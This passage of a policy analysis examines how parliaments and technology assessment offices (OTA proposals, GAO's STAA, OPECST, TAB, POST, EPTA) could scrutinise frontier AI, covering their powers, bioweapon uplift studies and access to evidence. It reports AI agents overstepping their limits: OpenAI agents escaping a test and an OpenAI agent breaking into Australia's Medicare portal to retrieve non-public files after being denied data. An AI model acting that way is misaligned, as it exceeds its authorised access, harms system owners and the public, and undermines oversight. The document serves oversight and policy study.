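Will mentions no new power over companies. If the 1972 Act's clauses on obtaining information survive, the new office could at least ask for whatever the government holds on frontier models.

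### Two drafts from a biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two other proposals in July 2026 as model bills that members could adopt. Both cover all emerging technology, although biotechnology prompted them.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write STAA into law as a permanent office of the GAO. The Comptroller General now runs it as one of several teams. The draft would require the Comptroller General to give STAA's staff "complete research independence" and consult congressional committees before appointing its director. Any member or committee could request work, and the director could also start a study. The GAO could hire AI specialists outside the usual civil service rules and take on fellows for up to two years.

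One duty in the draft is close to parliamentary oversight. When the president or an agency sends Congress a technology assessment or recommendation, any member could ask STAA to analyse it and look for alternatives. If a government testing body told Congress that a frontier model was safe, STAA's experts could check the body's reasoning, although they would still need the underlying data.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science and technology adviser with a small office. According to the commission's fact sheet, the office would direct members' questions to the right experts at STAA or the Congressional Research Service, and do extra research when neither covered the subject. It resembles the advisory office that the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019.

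The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser for a renewable five-year term from six candidates, three from the research service and three from STAA. The deputy would come from the other agency. Executive agencies would have to disclose information the adviser asked for unless a law forbade it, but companies would have no such duty. The office would arrange monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. Members already hear a lot from the industry, so the briefings' value would depend on whom else the adviser invited.

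Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution, so a majority in one chamber could remove the adviser after an unwelcome finding. Neither party could have done that alone on OTA's evenly split board.

Both drafts need correction before anyone introduces them. The Tech CONNECT draft's clause on the first appointment refers to the paragraph on removal, so read literally it requires congressional leaders to dismiss the adviser within 90 days. The Tech FUTURES draft ties its funding limit to a date in a subsection that contains no date.

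### Cost and duplication

OTA's last budget was about $22 million, or between $45 million and $50 million in today's dollars. One advocate estimates that a modern OTA would cost about $100 million a year. Takano and other supporters have asked for $6 million, presumably because they thought Congress might approve that amount.

The GAO's budget request gives a sense of how many staff these sums would fund. Its 2027 request came to $910 million, including receipts from other sources, for 3,210 full-time posts, or about $283,000 per post. At that rate, $6 million would pay for 21 people and $100 million for about 350. An office of 21, about a tenth of OTA's staff, could answer members' questions, read developers' safety reports and perhaps produce one or two long studies a year.

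The Tech FUTURES draft would authorise $13.4 million a year for STAA, enough for about 47 people, roughly the number it had when it began. The commission probably intends this money to add to what the GAO already spends, since it wants Congress to build on STAA's existing work, but the draft does not say so. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, as OTA's unfunded statute shows.

The GAO's leaders argue that Congress already has what it needs. Sterling Thomas, its chief scientist, told Duffany that the agency's services meet "almost any congressional S&T need". The 2019 review partly supports this, since it found no gap in full technology assessments. Answering members' questions within two weeks would also overlap with STAA's consultations and much of what the research service does. Congress could also enlarge STAA without recruiting a director, designing a board or finding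 a building.

Supporters of a new office reply that the existing agencies have other jobs. *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that the research service has to cover every topic before Congress. It also predicts that members would trust a body that both parties help to govern. Daniel Schuman, who wrote the 2020 study of OTA with Zachary Graves, told Duffany that technology assessment in Congress was in a poor state. He called for an independent office with its own budget line, but found it hard to imagine Congress creating one under present circumstances.

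The sponsors give a more personal reason in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026). Casten feels able to judge energy technology but not cybersecurity or gene drives. Obernolte hopes for legislation that deals with complex problems without unnecessarily hindering innovation, which may appeal to Republicans who associate expert offices with more regulation.

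For overseeing frontier AI, the choice of agency probably matters less than its instructions and funding. STAA already has scientists, and the GAO has shown that it can test released models without asking permission. Neither has yet given Congress an independent judgement of a named developer's safety claims. A new office with $6 million would have the same difficulty getting the companies' internal data, and fewer people to analyse it. Its advantage would be a board of members who had chosen its studies and would find it awkward to ignore them. Enlarging STAA would be quicker, and Congress could add a bipartisan committee to choose some of its AI studies, though none of the three proposals does both.

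H.R. 10946 had about two months to pass when its sponsors introduced it, and no hearing or vote had been reported by early December 2026. Bills that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Takano would then have to introduce the measure for a fifth time. The two model bills were further behind, as the biotechnology commission was still inviting members of Congress to sponsor them in July.

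## Technology assessment offices in European parliaments

While Congress argued about reviving OTA, several European parliaments kept similar offices running for more than 30 years. France's office dates from 1983, and Germany's has worked for the Bundestag since 1990. Several of these offices have now studied general-purpose AI.

The offices differ in who does the assessing. The *Organisational rules* of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) describe three arrangements: a permanent committee of members, a unit within parliament's administration, and an independent institution with a mandate to advise parliament. In France, members of parliament sign the reports. In Britain parliamentary staff write them, and in the Netherlands an outside institute does. Germany combines elements of these arrangements, with a research institute writing the reports under contract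 and a Bundestag committee choosing the topics and approving the results.

### France: members as assessors

The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST) consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators. Two or three of them, called rapporteurs, take on a study, question experts and present a text to their colleagues, who vote on whether to adopt and publish it. A committee or the leadership of either chamber can request a study, and OPECST can choose a subject itself, as it did with geoengineering. A council of scientists advises the members. The council spent part of its annual meeting in May 2025 on how researchers use AI (OPECST, 2025).

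OPECST's *Compte rendu* (2024) records that, as part of OPECST's anniversary in July 2023, the leaders of both chambers took the rare step of requesting a report on AI at the same time. The three rapporteurs presented it about 16 months later, on 28 November 2024. OPECST works faster on smaller products. In April 2026 it took four weeks to turn a public hearing on AI into recommendations. That month, members also considered a four-page scientific note on the pesticide acetamiprid, which a committee had requested in September 2025.

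OPECST did not adopt the pesticide note. Its rapporteurs, the far-right National Rally deputy Emeric Salmon and the Socialist senator Michaël Weber, had drawn on about 80 studies and, by Weber's account, disagreed about only one sentence. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026) records two objections from the chair, Stéphane Piednoir. The four-page note omitted the amounts of the chemical that researchers had measured, he said, and the rapporteurs had cited the European food safety authority without hearing from it. Weber replied that the figures were in the footnotes. Piednoir offered them a choice between rewriting the note after more hearings and putting it to a vote. Weber chose the vote, which tied six to six, and OPECST cancelled that afternoon's press conference.

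The advantage of the French design is that a deputy who has questioned experts for a year can use that knowledge when a bill comes up, without waiting for anyone to read a report. But the assessors' colleagues decide whether to publish the findings. Rapporteurs who concluded that a developer's safety tests were inadequate would face the same kind of vote, and their opponents could almost always ask for more data first.

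### Germany: an institute under contract

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag (TAB) under a contract with the Bundestag since 1990, with two partner institutes since 2013. TAB's activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB, 2026) describes the office's task as supporting parliament in making laws and in scrutinising the government's handling of technological change. Parliamentary oversight is therefore part of TAB's purpose, at least officially.

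The Bundestag decides what TAB studies. In the spring of 2026, all the parliamentary groups and specialist committees could propose topics, and they submitted about 50. TAB drew up project plans, the rapporteurs for technology assessment made a preliminary selection, and the research committee approved 12 studies on 24 June. The rapporteurs, one member from each parliamentary group, meet monthly and work by consensus, from choosing topics to approving finished reports. A TAB report therefore reaches the Bundestag with the agreement of every parliamentary group, although any one of them could in principle hold it up.

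TAB's main product is a long interdisciplinary study that ends with policy options. It introduced a shorter format, TA-Kompakt, for narrower or more urgent questions. It also writes topic profiles of about ten pages on emerging technologies, and four-page summaries of its long studies in German and English. In 2024 and 2025 it completed eight long studies, six short ones and 18 profiles. Excluding the profiles, that is about seven studies a year, far fewer than OTA completed at its busiest.

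The parliamentary calendar affects this work. After the early election of 2025, the rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September, when several finished reports were waiting for their approval.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is part of Parliament's own staff. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees it, and its best-known product is a four-page briefing that sets out the evidence and the main disagreements on one subject. Recent examples in the database of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network cover digital sovereignty, livestreamed child sexual abuse and the threat that quantum computers pose to digital security. POST informs the people who question ministers but does not do so itself. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee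 wrote to the AI minister.

The European Parliament's office, Scientific and Technological Options Assessment (STOA), works more like TAB. A panel of MEPs picks the topics, and outside researchers write most of the studies. The database lists sustainable urban mobility among its new projects.

### The Netherlands and Norway: institutes with a public role

The Dutch Rathenau Instituut and Norway's Teknologirådet (the Norwegian Board of Technology) advise their parliaments and are also responsible for encouraging public debate about technology. Both are publicly funded, and each has a board that decides what to study, so they can take up a subject before any politician asks about it. The Rathenau Instituut's new projects in EPTA's database include one on interoperability and digital autonomy and another called "Does convenience serve people?", which seems intended more for public debate than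 to answer a parliamentary committee's request.

The disadvantage, as with studies the GAO's technology team starts itself, is that there may be no committee waiting for the result. With frontier AI, though, starting early may matter more, because members cannot easily ask about a model or an incident they have not heard of.

Teknologirådet held EPTA's presidency in 2024 and led the network's joint report on AI and democracy. This was its largest recent contribution on AI, made for other parliaments as well as its own.

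### EPTA, a network without powers

Technology assessment bodies founded the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) in 1990, under the patronage of the president of the European Parliament. EPTA now has 23 members. Full members must work in Europe, serve a parliament, have their own budget and secretariat, and be competent in science and technology. Finland's Committee for the Future is a full member. Associates, including the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), take part in all EPTA's activities but have no vote on its council.

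EPTA's presidency changes every year, and its holder organises a conference and usually a joint report. Three or more members can also start a joint project, and the participants are solely responsible for the result. Staff from the member bodies meet online every month to compare methods. EPTA cannot summon a company, demand a document or require a parliament to debate anything. A small office benefits mainly by finding out what other members have already learned.

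EPTA's annual themes are reasonable subjects for parliaments, but a network that changes its theme every autumn cannot also keep a running account of what frontier models can do. Members chose generative AI in 2023, when Catalonia held the presidency, and AI and democracy in 2024. The theme in 2025, under France, was the energy mix, and when members met in Athens in November 2026 they discussed urban mobility.

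The 2024 report, on what AI might mean for democracy, is the best example of what EPTA can do. According to EPTA (2024), 19 members and associates each wrote about three topics in their own country or region: AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and the democratic control of AI. Teknologirådet added a chapter for policymakers that compared their accounts. Members presented the report at a conference in Norway's parliament on 21 October 2024. TAB's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2024) contains a German translation of the summary and the German chapter for the Bundestag.

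A legislator can use a report like this to learn quickly how other countries regulate deepfakes in elections. The nineteen offices described their own countries' policies and did not set out to assess developers, so their answers cannot establish whether a model built in San Francisco is safe.

### What the offices have studied since ChatGPT

According to *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), the Bundestag commissioned a study from TAB in early 2023, which made TAB one of the first parliamentary offices to work on generative AI. The study, which covered ChatGPT and similar language models, came out in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT itself. It explained how the models work, what people might use them for and what the consequences could be. Members of the Bundestag had just begun to hear about chatbots from constituents, so they most needed an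 explanation.

Since then TAB has mostly studied AI one use at a time. In a short study of deepfakes, it examined how they change people's trust in information and in the law, and which technical and legal measures could limit abuse without holding back innovation. TAB found that the technology had developed rapidly since the first deepfakes in 2017 and that deepfakes cause harm in many areas, although they have legitimate uses in education and entertainment. It also examined gaps in the law and possible responses by the state, engineers and civil society. TAB presented the findings to the research committee in December 2025.

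TAB's topic profile on "large action models", AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, warned of problems with privacy, trust and regulation. TAB is also studying AI in education and in local electricity systems. In June 2026 the committee approved a programme that adds studies on AI in healthcare, the media and the drafting of laws, and one on the potential and risks of AI agents.

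In Austria, the Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute writes short briefs for parliament and revises them. ÖAW-ITA (2024) is a six-page brief on language models in languages other than English, first written in May 2024 and updated in November 2025. It mentions ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others only as examples of language models. Still, revising a short text makes sense in a field where long reports are soon out of date, and the format would also suit a brief on what developers disclose about their tests.

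OPECST's members have followed AI more continuously than most. The summary of their report *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024) begins by saying that AI arouses both irrational fears and excessive expectations, and that it has become a political matter that calls for democratic control. The rapporteurs had heard conflicting forecasts from two of the field's best-known researchers. Yann LeCun expected much smaller advances in the coming years, while Yoshua Bengio thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive very soon.

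On 2 April 2026 OPECST returned to the subject with a public hearing on where AI was going and what people would use it for. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), Piednoir said that the 2024 report had foreseen some of the latest developments, but that others were arriving faster than members had imagined. Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, told members that in a year language models had gone from primary school to university level in some fields. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing research institute, said that agents raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on OPECST's scientific council, asked whether human control would always be possible, and pointed members to a later talk on AI safety.

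At the public hearing, the computer scientist Jean Ponce praised the politicians' 2024 report but said its summary was wrong to claim that industry dominated AI research, at least in computer vision and robotics. He made an exception for large language models, because universities struggle to get enough computing power for them. These models make up most frontier AI, so the academics whom a parliament would naturally ask for independent advice have little chance to build or study such systems themselves.

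Four weeks later two of the original rapporteurs, Alexandre Sabatou and Corinne Narassiguin, presented seven recommendations. The first five concern support for French research and start-ups, diverse basic research, smaller models that use less energy, AI's effect on the climate, and training for workers and students. The sixth is for firms to address employees' hidden use of AI tools. Narassiguin also said that AI companies could not escape responsibility, and called for strict enforcement of EU rules, with penalties for companies that break them.

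Most of this advice would help France use AI and compete in it. The rapporteurs spoke of AI companies as a group and did not discuss how any of them tests its models. They also told colleagues that reasoning models produce only an illusion of mathematical reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with Pérez's evidence that such models could already assist with advanced mathematics. Members who accepted the rapporteurs' description might underestimate the systems they have to regulate.

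### TAB's report on AI and biological weapons

TAB came much closer to the subject of frontier AI in a report suggested by the Bundestag's Defence Committee and completed in 2026. The committee wanted to know whether AI could make biological weapons easier to produce or more dangerous, whether existing controls were adequate, and how to improve them. EPTA's database entry *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence* dates the project from September 2024 to April 2026.

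Harald König of TAB wrote the report with help from Arnold Sauter, using public sources and papers that TAB commissioned from outside experts. ZNF's *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence* describes one of these papers, which a centre at the University of Hamburg prepared with a university in Vienna. Over five months, ending in March 2025, the two institutions examined what knowledge and technology a person would need to make and use a biological weapon. One advantage of commissioning this work separately from work on AI is that the practical obstacles to making a weapon change slowly. The paper was therefore still useful a year later, when most of the AI models of early 2025 had successors.

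The full text of the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) includes a long review of tests on named models. Many of these are "uplift" studies, which compare the results of people working with AI to those of people with only ordinary internet tools. König took some of the figures from Anthropic's system cards, up to the one for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), and others from the UK AI Security Institute, Zhang and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues.

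| Test | Participants | Reported result | Limits that König noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | People with basic technical training | Scores 2.53 times those of the internet-only group | Anthropic did not give statistical significance or explain the scoring in detail |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | Experts with doctorates | Scores about twice those of the internet-only group | The same |
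| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to mid-2025 | People without a scientific background | Produced feasible written protocols 4.7 times as often | The institute did not name the models or describe the tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Students with little or no experience of complex biology experiments | A 4.16-fold improvement across all tests | Mostly multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect real work |
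| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience | 5.2 per cent completed the core laboratory tasks with AI, 6.6 per cent without | Simplified tasks in a laboratory that was already equipped |

König concluded that the results of uplift studies and similar exercises are inconsistent and that outsiders can hardly check them. Researchers and companies often withhold the tasks, the original data or the graders' qualifications, usually citing security. König also noted that Anthropic's results fell below thresholds the company had set itself, and that the results for different Claude models are not strictly comparable because some groups had three days and others four.

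Legislators need this kind of reading because the headline numbers are easy to misunderstand. For example, König calls the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues an improvement in performance, but a footnote shows that it is an odds ratio. A student who would get 20 per cent of the answers right alone has odds of 0.25 (20 right for every 80 wrong). Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 1.04, or about 51 per cent right. That is a large improvement, but a legislator who multiplied 20 per cent by 4.16 would expect 83 per cent.

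The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the most realistic of the five, and it found no significant difference between the groups. But the percentages correspond to only about four successes with AI and five without it. With so few successes, a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect, even a doubling of the success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which were a year old when the Bundestag received the report. TAB's English summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, describes the trial as suggesting that AI is no more effective than ordinary internet tools for such beginners, which is a slightly stronger claim than the results can support.

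Overall, TAB is more cautious and concludes that the evidence does not settle whether AI could substantially lower the barriers to making biological weapons. Current data suggest that this is unlikely for people with little or no specialist knowledge, but nobody can reliably predict how that will change. Hardly any research covers people with some training, such as doctoral students in biology, and TAB calls for more trials and continuous monitoring.

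The summary sets out policy options in four areas. Germany could support EU-wide rules that make companies screen orders for synthetic genetic material. It could consider controlled access to powerful AI tools for biological design, with a panel of experts who reassess the risks as the technology changes. It could support the working group that is trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Finally, it could expand research on defence and cooperate with AI developers to identify users with malicious intent. None of these options would require developers of general-purpose models to show their test data to anyone. This is surprising, since König had found that the secrecy of the tests was one of the main reasons their results were so hard to judge.

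The research committee approved the report on 8 July 2026 and held a 90-minute public discussion the same day. In a foreword, the committee's chair, Karl Lauterbach, and five rapporteurs called the report an up-to-date and sound basis of information for the Bundestag. The programme in TAB's *Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence* allotted ten minutes to König, followed by five experts from the German armed forces' microbiology institute, the biosecurity organisations SecureBio and Sentinel Bio, a protein design laboratory and a peace research institute. It listed nobody from a company that develops frontier models, so no one present could explain why Anthropic had left out the statistical significance of its results.

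### Should an office judge a developer's safety claims?

König's report assesses second-hand evidence about the dangerous capabilities of named frontier models. TAB did not test any models or obtain unpublished data, and the report covers only one danger. EPTA's 2024 report and OPECST's 2026 recommendations deal with AI's effects on society or with national policy, and neither examines how a particular developer handles safety.

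Many people in the field would not regard that as a failing. TAB describes its product as nonpartisan knowledge for orientation, along with options for action. Weber similarly told colleagues that the pesticide note was a scientific text and that the office had no business deciding members' political positions. On this view, an office should explain a technology, bring in people whom politicians seldom hear, and leave judgements about companies to regulators with the legal powers to investigate them. Most decisions about AI that reach a parliament concern schools, jobs, elections or public services, and good explanations help with all of those. An office that accused a developer of carelessness on incomplete evidence might also lose the trust of the parties that approve its work.

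The opposing view starts from the same weakness in the evidence. If only the company that sells a model has tested it in detail, a general explanation of AI leaves members dependent on that company for the facts that matter most. Members could not tell if a reassuring result rested on a handful of people. TAB's mandate includes scrutiny of the German government, which cannot set sensible rules for frontier models without knowing whether the published tests are any good. Chatila's doubt about human control also calls for evidence about particular systems, since some may be much easier to control than others.

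The disagreement is smaller than it looks. König criticised the companies' evidence without accusing anyone of negligence, and a consensus body that includes every group in the Bundestag still approved the report. An office can say that a company did not publish the size of its test groups, or that two results are not comparable, without taking a political position. Any legislator could then raise those points with the company in a hearing. But to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, an office would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision belongs to elected members.

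TAB will soon have to decide how far to go in its new study of AI agents, part of a programme that runs to the end of 2027. It could describe agents as a class, as it did in its topic profile, and list the benefits and risks for German firms and households. It could also follow König's approach to biology by comparing what each leading developer has published about keeping its agents within their instructions and noting what each has left out.

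## Access to evidence about frontier models

König could criticise Anthropic's tests only as far as Anthropic had described them. Premise 3, that a standing body can obtain the evidence that matters, therefore depends on what kind of access the body has. There are four levels:

1. Published documents. Anyone can read a company's safety framework or the report it issues with a new model. The company decides what goes in, except where a law prescribes the contents.
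2. Voluntary testimony and briefings. A witness agrees to appear and chooses how much to tell.
3. Compelled papers and witnesses. A body orders somebody to attend or to hand over records, and can punish a refusal.
4. Direct testing. Evaluators run their own tests on the model, ideally before its release and without the safeguards that customers meet.

Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot help an amateur attack a hospital's network. The published report gives a score, and at a briefing an executive explains why the score is reassuring. If the legislature compels the developer to hand over documents, they might include the full results and emails from employees who disagreed. An evaluator with access to the model could set a harder test and see whether the answer changes, which is the only way for the legislature to avoid relying on the developer's own records.

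### What the law gives each body

Any parliamentary body can read published documents and invite volunteers. The differences lie in compulsion and testing.

| Body | Power to compel evidence | Means of testing models |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Information from the government only | None |
| TAB and POST | None | None of their own |
| OPECST | For up to six months, if its chamber agrees | None of its own |
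| OTA under the 1972 Act | By majority vote of its board | Through contractors |
| GAO | Agency records; company records only in special cases | Released models |
| UK select committee | Yes, with weak penalties | None |
| US congressional committee | Yes, with criminal penalties | None of its own |

Section 47 of Finland's constitution entitles parliamentary committees to information from ministers and public authorities. The Committee for the Future could therefore ask the Finnish government what it knows about frontier models and expect an answer. The committee has no such right against companies, so it relies on them to give evidence voluntarily.

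OPECST has an unusual power for a technology assessment office. A 1958 French ordinance on the workings of parliament allows its rapporteurs to ask their chamber for the powers of a committee of inquiry for up to six months. Anyone who refuses to appear before such a committee risks two years in prison and a fine of €7,500. Two rapporteurs who thought a company was hiding something could therefore turn a study into an investigation if their colleagues agreed.

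OTA's board, not its staff, held the power to issue subpoenas. Each subpoena needed the votes of a majority of the board's members, and because the board was evenly split between the parties, this required support from both. The Act sets no penalty for ignoring a subpoena. The general law on contempt of Congress covers committees of either house and joint committees that the two houses set up by resolution, and a company's lawyers might well argue that OTA's board was neither. The subpoena clause is still law, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has had no such board since OTA closed, so nobody can use the clause at present.

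The GAO has stronger rights to information from federal agencies than from private companies. Title 31 of the US Code, section 716, requires agencies to give the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, information about their activities, with exceptions for some intelligence work and for certain records that the White House certifies as too sensitive. The GAO can sue an agency that refuses, though a judge dismissed its 2002 suit for the records of Vice-President Dick Cheney's energy task force. It can subpoena a private company only for records that another law or the company's own agreement already entitles it to see. Many federal contracts give it that right. The GAO could therefore examine a developer's records of work for a federal department, but not the developer's tests of a model that only its own staff use.

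UK select committees have broad formal powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, can require written evidence and documents and examine witnesses. Ignoring a committee's summons is a contempt of Parliament, but the House of Commons last imprisoned somebody for contempt in 1880 and last imposed a fine in 1666. When Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to give evidence to an inquiry into fake news, the House passed a resolution admonishing him in 2019 but took no further action. A select committee also cannot order a secretary of state to produce papers, because that requires a vote of the whole House.

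Congressional committees have stronger powers to compel evidence. Defying one of their subpoenas is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and two former advisers to President Trump, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months for it in 2024. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is weaker when the administration sympathises with the witness.

None of these bodies has a legal right to test an unreleased model. How thoroughly they can test a released model depends largely on how the developer distributes it. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way. A parliamentary office in Europe can therefore do its most thorough testing on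 models from companies that its parliament has little hope of summoning. For other models, it can buy access as a customer, as the GAO's undercover investigators did, but the company's safeguards stay on.

### Companies based abroad

A parliament cannot punish people for contempt while they are abroad. A Commons committee faced this problem in 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeatedly declined to give evidence on disinformation. The committee could only warn him to expect a formal summons the next time he visited Britain.

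That November the same committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American software entrepreneur who was suing Facebook, was in London and had some of Facebook's internal documents. Because he was in the country, the Commons could use its power to compel evidence, and it sent an official to his hotel with an order to produce them. Kramer eventually handed them over, although a Californian court had sealed them, and the committee published about 250 pages.

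Foreign courts do not enforce a parliamentary committee's summons, and treaties on legal assistance generally cover criminal cases, not parliamentary inquiries. A committee can summon the company's local subsidiary instead, but the staff of a sales office may have none of the records it wants. The penalties can also be trivial. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 limits a corporation's fine for contempt to A$25,000. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI has been spending more than A$717,000 a day on a review of its agents' past behaviour, so the maximum fine equals about 50 minutes of that spending.

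Companies often appear anyway because they want something from the country. In September 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal, an inquiry in Canberra called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined, but the company flew in its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Both companies hope to expand in Australia with data centres and research laboratories. An inquiry in a smaller market with nothing to offer them would have less success getting them to appear.

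Committees can also get evidence about companies based abroad from former employees. Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses in British courts if they break a confidentiality agreement while giving evidence to a Westminster committee. But a court in California need not give them the same protection, so an American witness still takes a risk.

### Who receives the reports that frontier AI laws require

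Frontier AI laws have begun to require some disclosures that used to be voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. Members of any parliament can read these documents, so the law also benefits a Finnish committee that has no power over OpenAI.

The more sensitive material goes to the executive. SB 53's incident reports and summaries of in-house risks go to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The law exempts both from public records requests. The state legislature gets three things:

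- From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send it an annual report on the incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated.
- The attorney general must send a similar annual report on what whistleblowers have disclosed.
- The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

A Californian legislator might learn from the first of these that nine incidents occurred in a year, but not that seven involved the same company. The law also allows officials to send the legislature an individual incident report after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. They have no duty to send one, even if a committee chair asks for it.

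New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same pattern. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and issue annual reports.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in the powers it gives the executive. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, a more serious penalty than any a select committee can impose. The European Parliament, by contrast, receives periodic reports from the Commission on how the Act is working. Its members can question the Commission about a particular model, but the Act gives them no right to see the Commission's file, and its confidentiality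 rules protect trade secrets.

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal framework for frontier models, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Any federal law that makes developers report to an agency would widen Congress's access, even without a clause on congressional access, because the GAO has a right to the agency's records. Such a law could strengthen that access by naming committees that must receive incident reports, or weaken it with an exemption.

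### What AI security institutes let parliaments see

AI security institutes test frontier models mostly by agreement with developers. A developer gives the institute access to a model, sometimes before release and with fewer safeguards than the version customers use, and the institute tells the developer what it finds. The developer gets expert testing, some of it by people with access to classified knowledge of weapons. The British institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, works under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024.

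At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to submit new models to the British institute. By May 2024, a Commons committee had found that some developers had not given the institute access, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee called on the next government to name them publicly. This was a sensible use of a select committee's position, since an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has good reason not to criticise them.

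Parliament relies on what the institute publishes and what its director and the responsible ministers tell committees. This can leave out a good deal. For example, the institute's figures on biological weapons protocols, which König used for the Bundestag, did not identify the models. Members would probably most want to know when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in that case, and no British law on frontier AI obliges anyone to inform Parliament.

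A committee can ask for a private briefing on such a disagreement, but it needs the minister's consent to get one. Congress has a better route through the GAO, whose right of access should extend to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's test results because the center belongs to a federal agency. The GAO must keep the records as confidential as the agency would, which addresses at least part of the companies' concern about trade secrets. A member of Congress who wanted a second opinion on the government's tests could ask the GAO for one without any developer's permission.

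### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened to one of its data portals from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later put before parliament. The main dates, in Australian time, are:

- 19 June: An OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, fails to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public files. The model is an internal one without the usual safeguards.
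- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- 20 August: Both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, for unrelated reasons.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff find the email about 36 hours after it arrived.
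- 15 September: They confirm that the weakness is real.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told, nine days after the email.
- 24 September: The breach is public knowledge, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach for the first 54 days, so no parliamentary body could have found out about it by asking. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before the government did. Kwon later agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company had not sent its email.

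Before any of this happened, a futures committee could have heard evidence on agents like that given to the Finnish committee in February 2026, and might have asked ministers whether government websites were ready for agents. It would have learned of the breach itself from the news in late September, and could then have invited OpenAI to explain.

How much a technology assessment office could have learned depends on its rights to get information from government agencies. An office with no such rights, like TAB or POST, could have explained after 24 September how the attack worked. An office with the GAO's rights could have examined the portal before June, and a competent security test might have found the weakness before OpenAI's model did. According to OpenAI's email, the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. The office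 could also have read that email from 11 September, if it had known to look.

A technology assessment office would have been most useful afterwards. OpenAI has said, based on its own review, that the agent saw no personal health records. The portal's records belong to the Australian government, so an office with access to them could have checked OpenAI's account without needing any documents from the company.

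A committee with subpoena power could have learned of the breach before the government did. The Hugging Face attack had already shown that OpenAI's agents could enter other organisations' systems, and OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches in the review that followed. When parliament created its AI committee on 20 August, the incident had been in the company's records for at least eight days. Members could have immediately asked OpenAI whether its agents had entered any Australian systems without permission, and a truthful answer might have come up to three weeks before the email.

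In practice the gain would have been smaller. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that parliament was still settling the committee's membership in late August and that the committee was taking submissions until 14 September. A standing committee would already have had members and staff. In March 2025, parliament's audit committee had recommended a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies (Medianet, 2025), but it wanted that committee to examine how the government managed AI rather than what developers did.

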